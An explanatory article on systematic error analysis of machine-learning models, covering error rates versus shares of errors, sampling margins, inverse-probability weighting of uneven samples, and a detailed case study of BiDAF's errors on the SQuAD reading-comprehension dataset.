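# Systematic error analysis of machine-learning models and the difficulty of sampling errors representatively

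## What error analysis is and what a sample of errors can show

Error analysis in machine learning is the study of which inputs a trained model gets wrong, what those inputs have in common, and why the model fails on them. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers usually judge a model by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that were not used to train it. The fraction of outputs that match the known answers is the model's accuracy, and the remaining fraction is its error rate.

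An accuracy score doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. A machine that reads handwritten house numbers for a post office might misread 200 of 10,000 envelopes, an accuracy of 98%. Those errors could be scattered among envelopes with smudged or shaky writing. Or 150 of them could fall on the 300 envelopes whose writers draw the figure 1 with a long upstroke, as many people in Germany and France do, so that it looks like a 7. The machine would then fail on half of the upstroke envelopes and about one in 200 of the rest. Accuracy is 98% in both cases, but in the second, the same households would keep losing their post, and an engineer could probably reduce these errors.

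The trouble with the upstrokes is a systematic error, one that recurs on inputs sharing some property. The 300 envelopes form a slice, a set of inputs that share a property. A slice's error rate is the fraction of its inputs that the model gets wrong (here 50%). People often confuse this with the slice's share of errors, which is the fraction of all the model's errors that fall in the slice (here 75%).

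Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) define a weak slice formally in *Domino*. Let S = 1 for inputs inside the slice and S = 0 for the rest, and let ℓ be the score of an output. The model's performance is degraded on the slice when E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε, meaning that its average score is lower inside the slice than outside by more than a margin ε, which the analyst picks. For models they trained themselves, they set ε at ten points of accuracy. The gap for the upstroke envelopes, 50% against 99.5%, easily exceeds this margin.

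An error taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting errors, such as "one read as seven", "smudged ink" and "digits touching". An error hypothesis is a claim about where or why the model fails, and it must be one that new data could refute. "The machine misreads ones with an upstroke" is a hypothesis about where. "It does so because almost none of its training envelopes came from continental Europe" is a hypothesis about why, and it takes much more work to establish.

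*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to extracting facts from medical records, defines systematic errors as errors with a common cause, such as a term that the program always misses because its dictionary lacks it. Adding the term to the dictionary fixes them all. Random errors, such as those due to new misspellings, have no single cause, and the guide advises developers to describe them and decide whether they are acceptable. This definition of systematic errors requires more than a shared property. An analyst who has just noticed the upstrokes knows a property the misreadings share but not their cause, and some of them could turn out to come from a thin blue pen popular in the same countries. The guide puts language models' inventions, meaning text with no basis in the source document, in a separate category.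 That seems hasty, since the guide also recommends checking whether errors correlate with prompt wording or input length, and inventions that did so would be systematic in the ordinary sense.

### The steps of an error analysis

Whatever tools they use, analysts choose inputs, decide which outputs are wrong, group the errors, explain the groups and test the explanations. Any step can go wrong, and a mistake made early is hard to notice later.

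The inputs come from a source population, such as a test set or a month of user requests. A sample is representative if rates in the population can be estimated from it without bias. The simplest way to get such a sample is to draw at random, but researchers often don't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, and found that 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easily available. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The paper illustrates the harm with the AIME, an American mathematics examination that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are manageable by hand. A model that makes mistakes with large numbers would rarely encounter them there, so even a careful analysis of its AIME errors would not reveal the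 weakness. The checklist in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has researchers justify how they chose their problems and discuss how a non-random choice affects their conclusions.

Deciding which outputs are wrong can be hard. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the apparent errors of language models on six physics benchmarks. In one problem, a ball of weight P rests on three others held together by a rope, and the model has to find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. On the three benchmarks built from published exercises, the physicists blamed the grader or the benchmark itself for 148 of 152 apparent errors and the model for four.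 Sorting all 152 by kind of physical misunderstanding would therefore have misclassified nearly all of them.

As a model improves, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of its apparent errors. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that ten standard test sets have wrong labels on at least 3.3% of their items on average. Suppose a test set of 10,000 items has wrong reference answers at that rate, and a model truly errs on 1% of the items. About 330 items will count against the model because the reference is wrong, and about 100 because the model is. About three quarters of the apparent errors then come from the test set. If the items with wrong references are concentrated in one subject, the model will look weak in that subject. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-written question set Humanity's Last Exam, warns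 of distortion from flaws that are not randomly spread. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with faulty questions or answers.

Such audits can miss errors because they review only questions that models were marked as getting wrong. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. *Jais 3* reviewed the items that at least one strong model had missed, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. Limiting the review in this way is a sensible use of experts' time, but it cannot catch a wrong answer that was marked correct because it agrees with a wrong key.

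Errors can be grouped consistently only if the categories are defined precisely. The claim that a model is bad on long questions cannot be checked until someone specifies a length. In *Errudite*, a tool for analysing the errors of language-processing models, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) recommend writing "longer than 20 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that a computer can find every such question and a colleague will get the same group. Even a precise category is still someone's choice. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the failures that people observe from the categories that researchers name, and both of these from the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly. A taxonomy with 17 categories may represent 17 failure modes, or far fewer, or far more.

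Explaining a weak slice is harder still, because different causes can produce the same errors. From a survey of reported cases, Eyuboglu and colleagues identify three common causes. Examples in the slice may be rare in the training data, like photographs taken at night. The model may have learned to rely on a feature that only correlates with the right answer (a shortcut). Or the training labels may be unusually bad in that slice. For the post office, adding more envelopes from the Continent would fix a shortage of examples, but it would not correct the labels if clerks had themselves entered upstroke ones as sevens.

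People also tend to explain a machine's failures by what they themselves would find difficult. In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) tested one such explanation, that hard prose causes errors, against successes as well as failures. The dataset asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and they called a question easy if all six systems they studied answered it exactly. If the explanation were right, the school grade level of a passage should separate the easy questions from the others. But when one question of each kind is picked at random, grade level puts them in the right order only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Difficult passages appear among the successes as well as the failures, which an analyst who reads only failures can't see.

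A test of an explanation changes only the suspected cause. For example, someone could redraw the 1s without their upstrokes and run the envelopes through the machine again. If it now reads them correctly, the upstrokes caused the errors, at least on those envelopes. Testing whether a lack of Continental training data is behind the problem would require retraining the machine with more of that data. Wu and colleagues, who built such rewriting into their tool, thought that tests that edit the input were rare in the literature, if they existed there at all. An edit can mislead by changing more than intended (a redrawn digit may also be neater). The errors that suggested a hypothesis are also weak evidence for it. Patterson and colleagues recommend that developers set aside one dataset for inspecting errors and adjusting the model, and leave the final test set unexamined, because once people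 have studied the test set's errors and fixed the model accordingly, accuracy on that set is higher than accuracy on new inputs.

### Share of errors and error rate

Someone who reads 1,000 errors and sees that 600 of them concern long questions will want to conclude that the model is bad at long questions. It doesn't follow. The share of errors is P(feature | error), the probability that an input has the feature given that the model got it wrong. The error rate of the slice is P(error | feature), the probability that the model gets an input wrong given that it has the feature. Bayes' theorem connects them:

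P(error | feature) = P(feature | error) × P(error) / P(feature)

Suppose the model answered 10,000 questions and got 1,000 wrong, so P(error) is 10%. Of the 10,000 questions, 6,000 are long, so P(feature) is 60%. The model got 600 of the long questions wrong, so P(feature | error) is also 60%. The formula gives P(error | feature) = 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.10. Long questions therefore have an error rate of 10%, the same as short questions (400 of 4,000) and the test as a whole. They account for most of the errors because most of the questions are long. If only 2,000 of the questions had been long, the same 600 errors would have meant an error rate of 30% on long questions.

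A sample of errors cannot show P(feature), the proportion of all inputs that have a given feature, because those inputs include ones the model got right. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that published taxonomies report the probability of a category given that an error occurred, not how often a model fails in that way in use.

A slice's share of the errors is useful because it limits how much a repair could achieve. A perfect fix for long questions would remove 60% of the errors, even though the model is no weaker on them than elsewhere. A slice can also have a high error rate but a small share. If the model gets 40 of 50 questions about legal Latin wrong, its error rate on them is 80%, but they account for only 4% of all errors. A developer with one week to improve the model might leave those questions alone, but a law firm would want them fixed.

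Wu and colleagues give a real example involving BiDAF, a neural network from 2016 that answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a passage. Several experts suspected that BiDAF can identify the type of answer needed, such as a person's name, but wrongly picks another item of that type. A reader of the 192 errors that fit this description, 5.7% of the total, would think the suspicion confirmed. But BiDAF marks exactly the right stretch for 68% of all questions, 80% of those whose answer is a name, date or similar item, and 79% of those where the passage also contains other items of the same type as the answer. Wu and colleagues also report 88% for the cases in which BiDAF chose something of the right type, but that figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out every case in which BiDAF chose the wrong type, all of which are errors. The groups behind the 80% and 79% figures are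 defined only by the inputs, and the small drop between them is enough to show that other items of the same type barely raise the error rate.

A category's share of errors can also change because the number of errors in other categories changed. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending research in theoretical physics, compares models with and without access to tools. On its Discover tasks, tools cut the model Qwen's calculation errors from 50 to 16, while its conceptual errors went from 26 to 24. Conceptual errors therefore rose from 34% to 60% of the two kinds combined. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that tools had made Qwen's grasp of physics worse, but *PHYRD* also reports the counts. In a comparison of 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 and conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75, so the share of conceptual errors grew partly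 because there were more of them.

### What a small sample can miss

Reading errors is slow, so analysts usually read only a sample, often about a hundred (from 50 to 200 in the ten papers that Wu and colleagues looked up). Even a perfectly random sample of a hundred errors supports weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it.

A type of error that makes up 1% of all errors has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being absent from a random sample of 100 errors. Missing one such type may not matter much, but if half of a model's errors belong to 50 different types of 1% each, the sample will on average miss 18 of them and catch most of the others only once or twice, which is too few to recognise them as types.

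If a type of error never appears in a sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its share of all errors. When the type makes up a fraction p of the errors, the chance of not seeing it in n draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A type that is absent from a sample of 100 errors may therefore still account for up to about 3% of all errors.

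A sample gives only a rough estimate of how common each error type found in it is. The 95% margin on a share p in a random sample of n errors is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a category with 20 of the 100 errors, the margin is about 8 points either way, so the true share could be anything from 12% to 28%. A category with 14 errors could easily outrank it in a second sample, and a bar chart that ranks them will not show this. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

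As models improve, more inputs must be graded to collect the same number of errors. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 100 errors takes about 10,000 graded inputs, and collecting 400 takes about 40,000. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is an extreme case. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra working in OpenAI's Codex, correctly answered 49 of its 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%, and a single error is too few to sort into categories. At a 2% error rate, collecting 100 errors would take about 5,000 problems. Running the agent on them would cost less than $15,000, at under $3 a problem, but physicists would first have to write and solve the problems.

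Nobody yet knows how fast new error types appear as a sample of errors grows. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that the number of discovered types rises at most with the logarithm of the number of errors. With their cautious choice of constant, and if discovery keeps pace with that limit, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many errors. They calibrated the relationship on the final category counts of published taxonomies, and nobody has yet tested it by counting the types in a single body of errors as the sample grows. It is plausible that discovery slows, because common types turn up early and random sampling is poorly suited to finding very rare failures.

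### Uneven sampling and how to correct for it

Analysts can save labour by looking where errors are common. A company that runs a language-model application will have logs of its exchanges with users, and some users will have flagged an answer as bad. Reading the flagged logs turns up errors quickly, but the resulting sample represents the errors that users flag rather than all the errors the application makes.

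Suppose users flagged 500 of 10,000 logs. Analysts read all 500 and find 200 errors. They also read 190 logs drawn at random from the other 9,500 and find 19 errors.

| | Logs | Logs read | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 190 | 19 | 50 | 950 |
| Together | 10,000 | 690 | 219 | | 1,150 |

The analysts have found 219 errors in 690 logs, an unweighted error rate of 32%. That rate applies only to the logs they read. They read every flagged log, but each unflagged log had only a 2% chance (190 in 9,500) of being read, so each one they read stands for 50. Counting each error in the unflagged logs 50 times gives 200 + 19 × 50 = 1,150 errors in 10,000 logs, an error rate of 11.5%. The flagged logs contain 91% of the errors the analysts read but only 17% of all errors.

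Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, treat the evaluation of models as a problem in survey sampling and give the general formula, named after Horvitz and Thompson:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Zᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the size of the source population, and the sum runs over the inputs in the sample. Zᵢ is the result for input i (1 for an error and 0 otherwise), and πᵢ is the probability that input i entered the sample. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the procedure could have produced equals the rate in the whole population. This requires that πᵢ be above zero for every input. If nobody reads any unflagged logs, weighting the flagged logs cannot correct for the missing ones.

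Treating the two kinds of log as strata, groups sampled separately, gives the same figure. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) weights the rate in each stratum by the stratum's size, which here gives 5% × 40% + 95% × 10% = 11.5%. The variance of this estimate is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by the square of the stratum's weight. The flagged logs add no variance because the analysts read them all, so the margin of about 4 points either way comes entirely from the 190 other logs in the sample.

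Reading all the flagged logs was a poor use of time for estimating the error rate. The most efficient method, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a number of readings in proportion to its size times the spread of its results. With 690 readings, that would mean about 55 flagged logs and 635 others, and the margin would shrink to about 2 points. The analysts would also have found fewer errors, about 85 instead of 219, so a team that wants examples to study should sample differently from one that wants to estimate a rate. The gains from stratifying vary. In tests on image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues needed about a tenth of the labels for the same precision on one dataset and about a fifth on another, but just as many on a third.

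Weights matter just as much for a taxonomy. If 100 of the 200 flagged errors and two of the 19 unflagged ones are rude answers, rudeness makes up 47% of the errors in the sample. Counting each unflagged error 50 times brings that down to 100 + 2 × 50 = 200 of 1,150 errors, or 17%. The unweighted share is higher because users see rudeness and flag it, while a polite but wrong answer is much easier to miss. Developers who relied on an unweighted chart would therefore work on rudeness first.

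This works because analysts set the probability that they read each log, even though they don't control which logs users flag. They can't do this when their only data is feedback that users chose to send. Suppose 1,000 exchanges bring in 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. If every user is equally likely to respond, 40% of the answers were good. If satisfied users respond 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 30% of the time, 800 answers were good and 200 were bad, so 80% were good. The feedback is the same in both cases, so analysts can't use it alone to work out the response rates they would need to divide by to estimate the share of good answers.

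Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated how selective feedback distorts estimates of answer quality. They took a public dataset of language-model answers scored by GPT-4 and counted 62.5% of the answers as good. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rate only some answers. When the chance of a rating depended on the topic alone, weighting by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond, the estimate from the raw ratings was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%, still 25 points too low. The weights corrected for the topic, which the analyst can see, but not for the effect of satisfaction on who responded.

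Morandi and Viswanathan got closer, with an estimate of 55% and a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, by assuming that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about two and a half times as often. Their claim that an operator can read such facts off any feedback channel is doubtful. An operator can count ratings, but calculating the rate at which satisfied users respond also requires knowing how many users are satisfied, which is unknown. Their estimate also benefited from using 7%, the average baseline response rate built into their simulator. Still, the problem they describe is large, since for one deployed system they cite a quality score of 34% from user ratings and an estimated 83% after correction. Having a person read a few hundred randomly drawn, unflagged logs would have provided a firmer basis for either number.

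## A reading-comprehension model whose errors were sorted by hand

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a passage of text. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) took 536 articles at random from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. For example, one worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted "gravity" in the phrase "falls under gravity". The dataset has 107,785 questions. At least two more people marked an answer to each question in the development and test sets, and a program gets credit for matching any of the marked answers.

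Researchers score the answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for the same words as a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (P), the fraction of the program's words that are in the reference, with recall (R), the fraction of the reference's words that the program gave: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "gravity", an answer of "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, but its exact match is zero.

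BiDAF is a neural network that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It turns each word of the passage and the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context, and computes how similar each passage word is to each question word. It uses these similarities to calculate which question words matter most to each passage word, and which passage words matter most to the question. The last layer gives each passage word two probabilities, one of being the first word of the answer and one of being the last. BiDAF returns the stretch of text for which the first word's start probability multiplied by the last word's end probability is highest. It always returns an answer, even if no stretch is a good candidate. On SQuAD's test set it scored 68.0% on exact match and 77.3% on F1.

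Seo and colleagues then picked 50 errors at random and sorted them by hand.

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise answer boundaries | 25 | "1 to 7" for "articles 1 to 7" |
| Syntactic complications and ambiguities | 14 | "A piece of paper" for "his last statement" |
| Paraphrase problems | 7 | "three-tier" for "primary education" |
| External knowledge needed | 2 | "Super Bowl 50" for "L" |
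| Several sentences needed | 1 | A whole clause for a list in the sentence before it |
| Incorrect preprocessing | 1 | "1641-1679" for "1679" |

The paper gives each category a name and one example, but no definition. BiDAF gets about 3,400 of the 10,570 development questions wrong, so the 50 errors were about 1.5% of the total. The sampling margin for the largest category is plus or minus 14 percentage points, and the last two categories contain only one error each.

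This was normal practice. Wu and colleagues randomly picked ten papers from leading conferences that either introduced a reading-comprehension model or focused on error analysis. Four of the papers examined 50 errors, one examined 55, four examined 100 and one examined 200. The average was 85.5, and the samples were often less than 5% of the model's errors. Explanations in such papers tended to be guesses. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018), one of the ten, suggests that a model called R-Net makes fewer boundary errors "perhaps" because of one of its components, and leaves a proper search for root causes to future work.

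### Ten people rebuild one category

Wu and colleagues tested whether other people could reproduce Seo and colleagues' categories. They recruited four graduate students and six researchers or engineers from industry, who had each developed between one and six reading-comprehension models. The participants read the published error analysis and then tried to find every error in a given category. They used Errudite, which lets a user write a query such as "the question has more than 20 tokens and the answer is a person's name" and returns every matching question, including those the model answered correctly.

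"Imprecise answer boundaries" seemed the easy category to reproduce, and participants rated their confidence that they had matched the published category at 4.8 out of 5 on average. But their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, or very roughly 470 to 1,500 errors. Two of their definitions show how the groups could differ so much in size.

| | By position | By overlap |
|---|---|---|
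| Rule | The answer starts and ends within two words of where it should | Not an exact match, but F1 is above 0.7 |
| Share of all errors | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| "1 to 7" for "articles 1 to 7" | Included | Included (F1 = 0.86) |
| "under gravity" for "gravity" | Included | Excluded (F1 = 0.67) |
| The last seven words of a ten-word answer | Excluded | Included (F1 = 0.82) |

Both rules are reasonable. Under the overlap rule, only the returned text matters, wherever in the passage it came from. The position rule was designed to exclude answers that resemble the reference but come from another place. Both are consistent with the paper by Seo and colleagues, which doesn't specify which to use.

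Allowing for sampling error, Seo and colleagues' figure of 50% could be as low as 36%, which is still above the 31% that the participants' groups averaged. Reading 500 errors would have reduced the margin of error but not resolved the disagreement over definitions.

It is also debatable how many boundary errors are really errors. For example, someone who asks which articles of a regulation guarantee equal treatment would be satisfied with "1 to 7". Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied Errudite to questions about images, for which the dataset records up to ten people's answers. Questions with more than five different human answers accounted for 29.9% of one model's errors, and Wu and colleagues concluded that these errors should probably not count as mistakes.

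The participants were less confident about other categories. Six of the ten disagreed with Seo and colleagues' example of a paraphrase problem. Some took "paraphrase" to mean that the question and the passage express the same thing in different words, while others thought it meant that the model's answer is a reworded version of the right one. For errors on questions that need several sentences to answer, the average confidence was 2.8 out of 5, and the groups covered 13.5% of errors on average, compared with 2% in the original analysis.

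That 2% is hard to believe given the dataset's own documentation. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled four questions from each of 48 articles by hand and found that 13.6% required combining sentences. If that share held overall and such questions produced only 2% of the errors, BiDAF's error rate on them would be about 5%, compared with 32% overall, and the supposedly harder questions would be far easier than the rest. The 2% is a single error in a sample of 50, which is weak evidence for any rate. The two teams probably also defined the category differently. Seo and colleagues gave each error only one label, so an error that involved both several sentences and awkward syntax had to go under one or the other.

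The rule for choosing among labels can matter as much as their definitions. Beesetty (2026) studied this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, using the errors of twelve language models on mathematics problems in eleven languages. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 5, also inspected the errors and recorded the evidence for each category separately. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one with any evidence. Half of the 1,546 errors had evidence for more than one category. The category Beesetty was most interested in, where a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it, accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of the errors, depending only on the order.

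Beesetty's study also gives some reason to think that sorting errors by hand can be reliable. Pairs of native speakers who had the same definition and worked example agreed reasonably well on whether an error belonged to this category. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this excludes cases that the second speaker found unclear. Seo and colleagues' readers had an example but no definition.

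### Does BiDAF get distracted?

BiDAF wrongly answered "John Debney" to the question "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" The passage says that Debney made a new arrangement of the theme in 1996 and that Murray Gold provided another for the series' return in 2005. Four of the ten participants independently suspected that BiDAF had a general weakness for distractors like this, which are wrong items of the right type.

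Wu and colleagues turned this suspicion into a query with several conditions and checked the accuracy as they added each one.

| Questions that remain | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The reference answer is an entity (a name, date, number or similar item) | 80% |
| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is of that type too | 88% |
| BiDAF's answer shares no words with the reference | 0% (192 questions) |

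The table's earlier rows show that BiDAF usually handles distractors correctly. The 192 questions in the last row, 5.7% of all errors, seem to confirm the hypothesis only when read alone. Participants who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building similar groups.

Comparing BiDAF's 80% accuracy on all entity questions with its 79% on those with a distractor understates the effect of distractors, because the first group contains the second. If nine in ten entity questions had a distractor, these figures would imply 89% accuracy on the rest. If only half did, they would imply 81%. It would have been better to compare entity questions with and without distractors. Rondeau and Hazen counted the competing entities and found that the proportion of questions that six systems all answered correctly fell as the number of competitors rose. Distractors therefore seem to make questions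 harder, but not by enough to make these questions a weak point of BiDAF.

BiDAF's larger weakness is on questions whose answers are not entities, which the query removed at its first step. Rondeau and Hazen found that entities were the answer to 41% of the development questions. If Wu and colleagues' software tagged a similar share of answers as entities, BiDAF's accuracy on the removed questions must be about 60%, and those questions must account for roughly three quarters of its errors. Correcting all 192 cases of distraction would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points.

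### Removing the distractor

The accuracy figures don't show what caused the 192 errors. In the passage about Doctor Who, for example, either the distractor or the need to link two sentences could have misled BiDAF. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with the meaningless symbol "#" in each of the 192 passages and ran BiDAF again.

In 91 cases (47%, printed as 48% in the paper), removing the distractor corrected BiDAF's answer. In 56 cases (29%), BiDAF gave a different wrong answer, nearly always another entity of the same type. Distractors seem to be the problem in these cases too, although removing one was not enough.

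In the other 45 cases (23%), BiDAF returned the "#" that had replaced its earlier answer. One question asks how many of Jacksonville's residents are younger than 18. The passage gives 23.9% for people under 18 and 10.5% for those from 18 to 24. BiDAF first answered 10.5%, and when "#" replaced that number, it returned the symbol. The second answer can't have been due to a competing number, so it was probably due to the words around the symbol.

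The experiment lacks a control. BiDAF must always return some stretch of the passage, so deleting its first choice makes it choose another, which will sometimes be correct whatever caused the error. Showing that distractors are special would require deleting the chosen answer in errors that don't fit the hypothesis and checking whether fewer than 47% become correct. Without that comparison, the result shows that the distractor was necessary for the 91 errors, but not that they occurred because it was the same type of entity as the correct answer.

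Rewriting can also weaken an explanation that looks obvious. When asked what year the chemist John Mayow died, BiDAF answered "1641-1679". Seo and colleagues attributed the error to preprocessing, which had treated the two years as a single token, so BiDAF could not return "1679" alone. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors of this sort, or 0.8% of the total, and in 13 of them they could separate the years by adding spaces around the dash. BiDAF then answered only four of the 13 correctly. It still returned the whole range in five and gave another wrong answer in four.

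One participant noticed that BiDAF did badly on "why" questions and gave answers that were too long. He suspected that it would give shorter answers to "what" questions, so he used Errudite to replace "Why" and the following verb with "What is the reason that". Of 151 rewritten questions, 46 got a shorter answer and six got a longer one. But F1 improved for only 19, so the wording of the question explains little of BiDAF's poor performance on "why" questions.

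### Comparing failures with successes

Rondeau and Hazen also tried to explain errors on SQuAD without relying on their own impressions, but they used prediction instead of rewriting. They ran two versions each of three networks, BiDAF, ReasoNet and FusionNet. They called a question easy if all six systems gave an exact match and hard if none got even a partial match. Of the 10,570 development questions, 5,874 were easy and 429 were hard.

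They read a random selection of mostly hard questions and thought of a property that might explain the failures. They then wrote a program to measure that property on every question and tested whether it separated easy questions from the others. They scored each property by how often it correctly ordered an easy question and one that wasn't easy. They accepted a property if it scored at least 60% or improved the prediction when combined with those already accepted. The school grade level of the text scored 53% and was rejected.

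Properties less related to what humans find difficult did better. Counting how many words from the question appear within ten words of the reference answer gave 60%. Checking whether the answer is an entity gave 63%, and adding the number of competing entities raised that to 65%. All the accepted properties together reached 71%, and adding readability measures did not improve the result.

Rondeau and Hazen inferred from these results a simple strategy that would produce similar successes and failures. The systems behave as if they identify the type of answer the question needs, find candidates of that type in the passage, and return the one with the most question words nearby. For the question "When will Roman numerals be used again to denote the Super Bowl number?", all six systems returned the only date in the passage. The right answer was "Super Bowl LI", which is an event and not the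 usual sort of answer to "when". The strategy also fits the Jacksonville case, where BiDAF chose the symbol right beside the number 18, which appeared in the question.

A strategy inferred from correlations needs to be tested by changing the input, and Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already done this in 2017. They gave systems SQuAD passages with added sentences that shared many words with the question but didn't answer it, and accuracy fell substantially. Still, a score of 71% means that ranking by the properties puts nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order, so much of what makes a question hard for these systems remains unexplained. Rondeau and Hazen also doubted that the networks literally carry out the three steps.

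Rondeau and Hazen thought the way people had written the questions might be responsible. Crowdworkers looked at a paragraph while writing, and the quickest way to write a question is to turn one of the paragraph's sentences into one. Rajpurkar and colleagues had foreseen this, so they disabled copying and pasting and urged the workers to use their own words. Rondeau and Hazen suspected that this was not enough, but they could not test it without repeating the data collection. If they are right, a developer can learn little from an error analysis on SQuAD about how a model would handle questions from people who want to know the answer.

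### What queries and edits cannot do

Wu and colleagues recommend defining groups of errors precisely, looking at all the relevant inputs (including those the model got right), and testing explanations explicitly. All three principles are sound, but they are easier to follow for some explanations than for others.

A query can only use properties that a program can measure. Question length is easy to measure, and entity types are fairly easy, although the software that tags them makes mistakes. "Paraphrase" was harder. Wu and colleagues wrote a query for it themselves, and participants rated its accuracy only 3.1 out of 5 on average. An analyst who relies on queries may therefore come to favour explanations that are easy to write as code. A precise definition also isn't necessarily the right one. The position rule and the overlap rule are both precise, but a developer still has to decide which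 errors matter.

Some participants worried, with good reason, that edits would have side effects. The rule for "why" questions deletes a verb, so "Why is Priestley usually given credit" becomes "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit". If BiDAF's answer changes, the broken grammar could be the cause. A lone "#" mid-sentence is just as unnatural. Running an edit on questions that the model answered correctly would reveal some of this damage, since a harmless edit should not change those answers.

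The analysis also took Rondeau and Hazen three to four weeks, which they spent mostly on inventing and testing hypotheses. Errudite was meant to speed this up, and its users agreed that it did. But Wu and colleagues released its graphical interface only for questions about texts and images and did not expect to extend it, so analysts working on other tasks have to write code.

Examining every input also doesn't show why a model fails unless the test varies the suspected cause. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) examines all the errors of a newer network, ELECTRA, on passages with added distracting sentences, and reports accuracy by type of question. Accuracy was 42% on "why" and "how" questions but 56% to 57% on questions about times, places or numbers. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that ELECTRA has difficulty with causal reasoning. But BiDAF was also weak on "why"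 questions in ordinary passages, and the answers to such questions are seldom a simple name or date. Low accuracy on "why" questions doesn't show which of these factors is responsible.

### Sample sizes in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still rely on samples of this size. *ACCORD* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses 30 randomly chosen failed runs on each of two benchmarks, which gives a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. A language model labelled the failures on one of the benchmarks. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images and documents, derives its error categories from 150 errors but bases their reported frequencies on 62 responses. *MASBench* (2026), a study of groups of cooperating agents, uses 40 failures per task, drawn from the lowest-scoring 30% of runs. It warns that its percentages are not failure rates. They also don't represent all failures,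 since milder ones could not be selected.

Other researchers now use a language model to label errors and read only a small sample themselves to check it. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's labels with people's on 50 errors, finds 92% agreement, and leaves the remaining errors to GPT-5.4. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. For *AgentVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all of its own failures and people reviewed 100 of the labels. The checks in *LongDS-Bench* (2026) covered two samples of 200, and in one the annotators chose their labels without seeing the model's.

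A few analyses are far larger. *GRIPS* (2026), on translating questions into database queries, classifies all 637 wrong answers that one system gave to 2,234 questions. It labels any answer that fits several categories by where that answer first went wrong. For *CangjieBench* (2026), a test of programming in a little-used language, researchers labelled 788 failures by hand, then used two language models to label the rest. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) covers 19,595 wrong answers from 28 models, and experts reviewed every label that language models proposed.

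These papers show a range of practice but not how common each approach is, and nobody seems to have repeated Wu and colleagues' survey for recent error analyses. The closest substitute, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers people's judgements of generated text more broadly. It reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 15% gave no sample size. Among the rest, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040. In none of the papers had the researchers calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

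## Reviewing every remaining mistake of an image classifier

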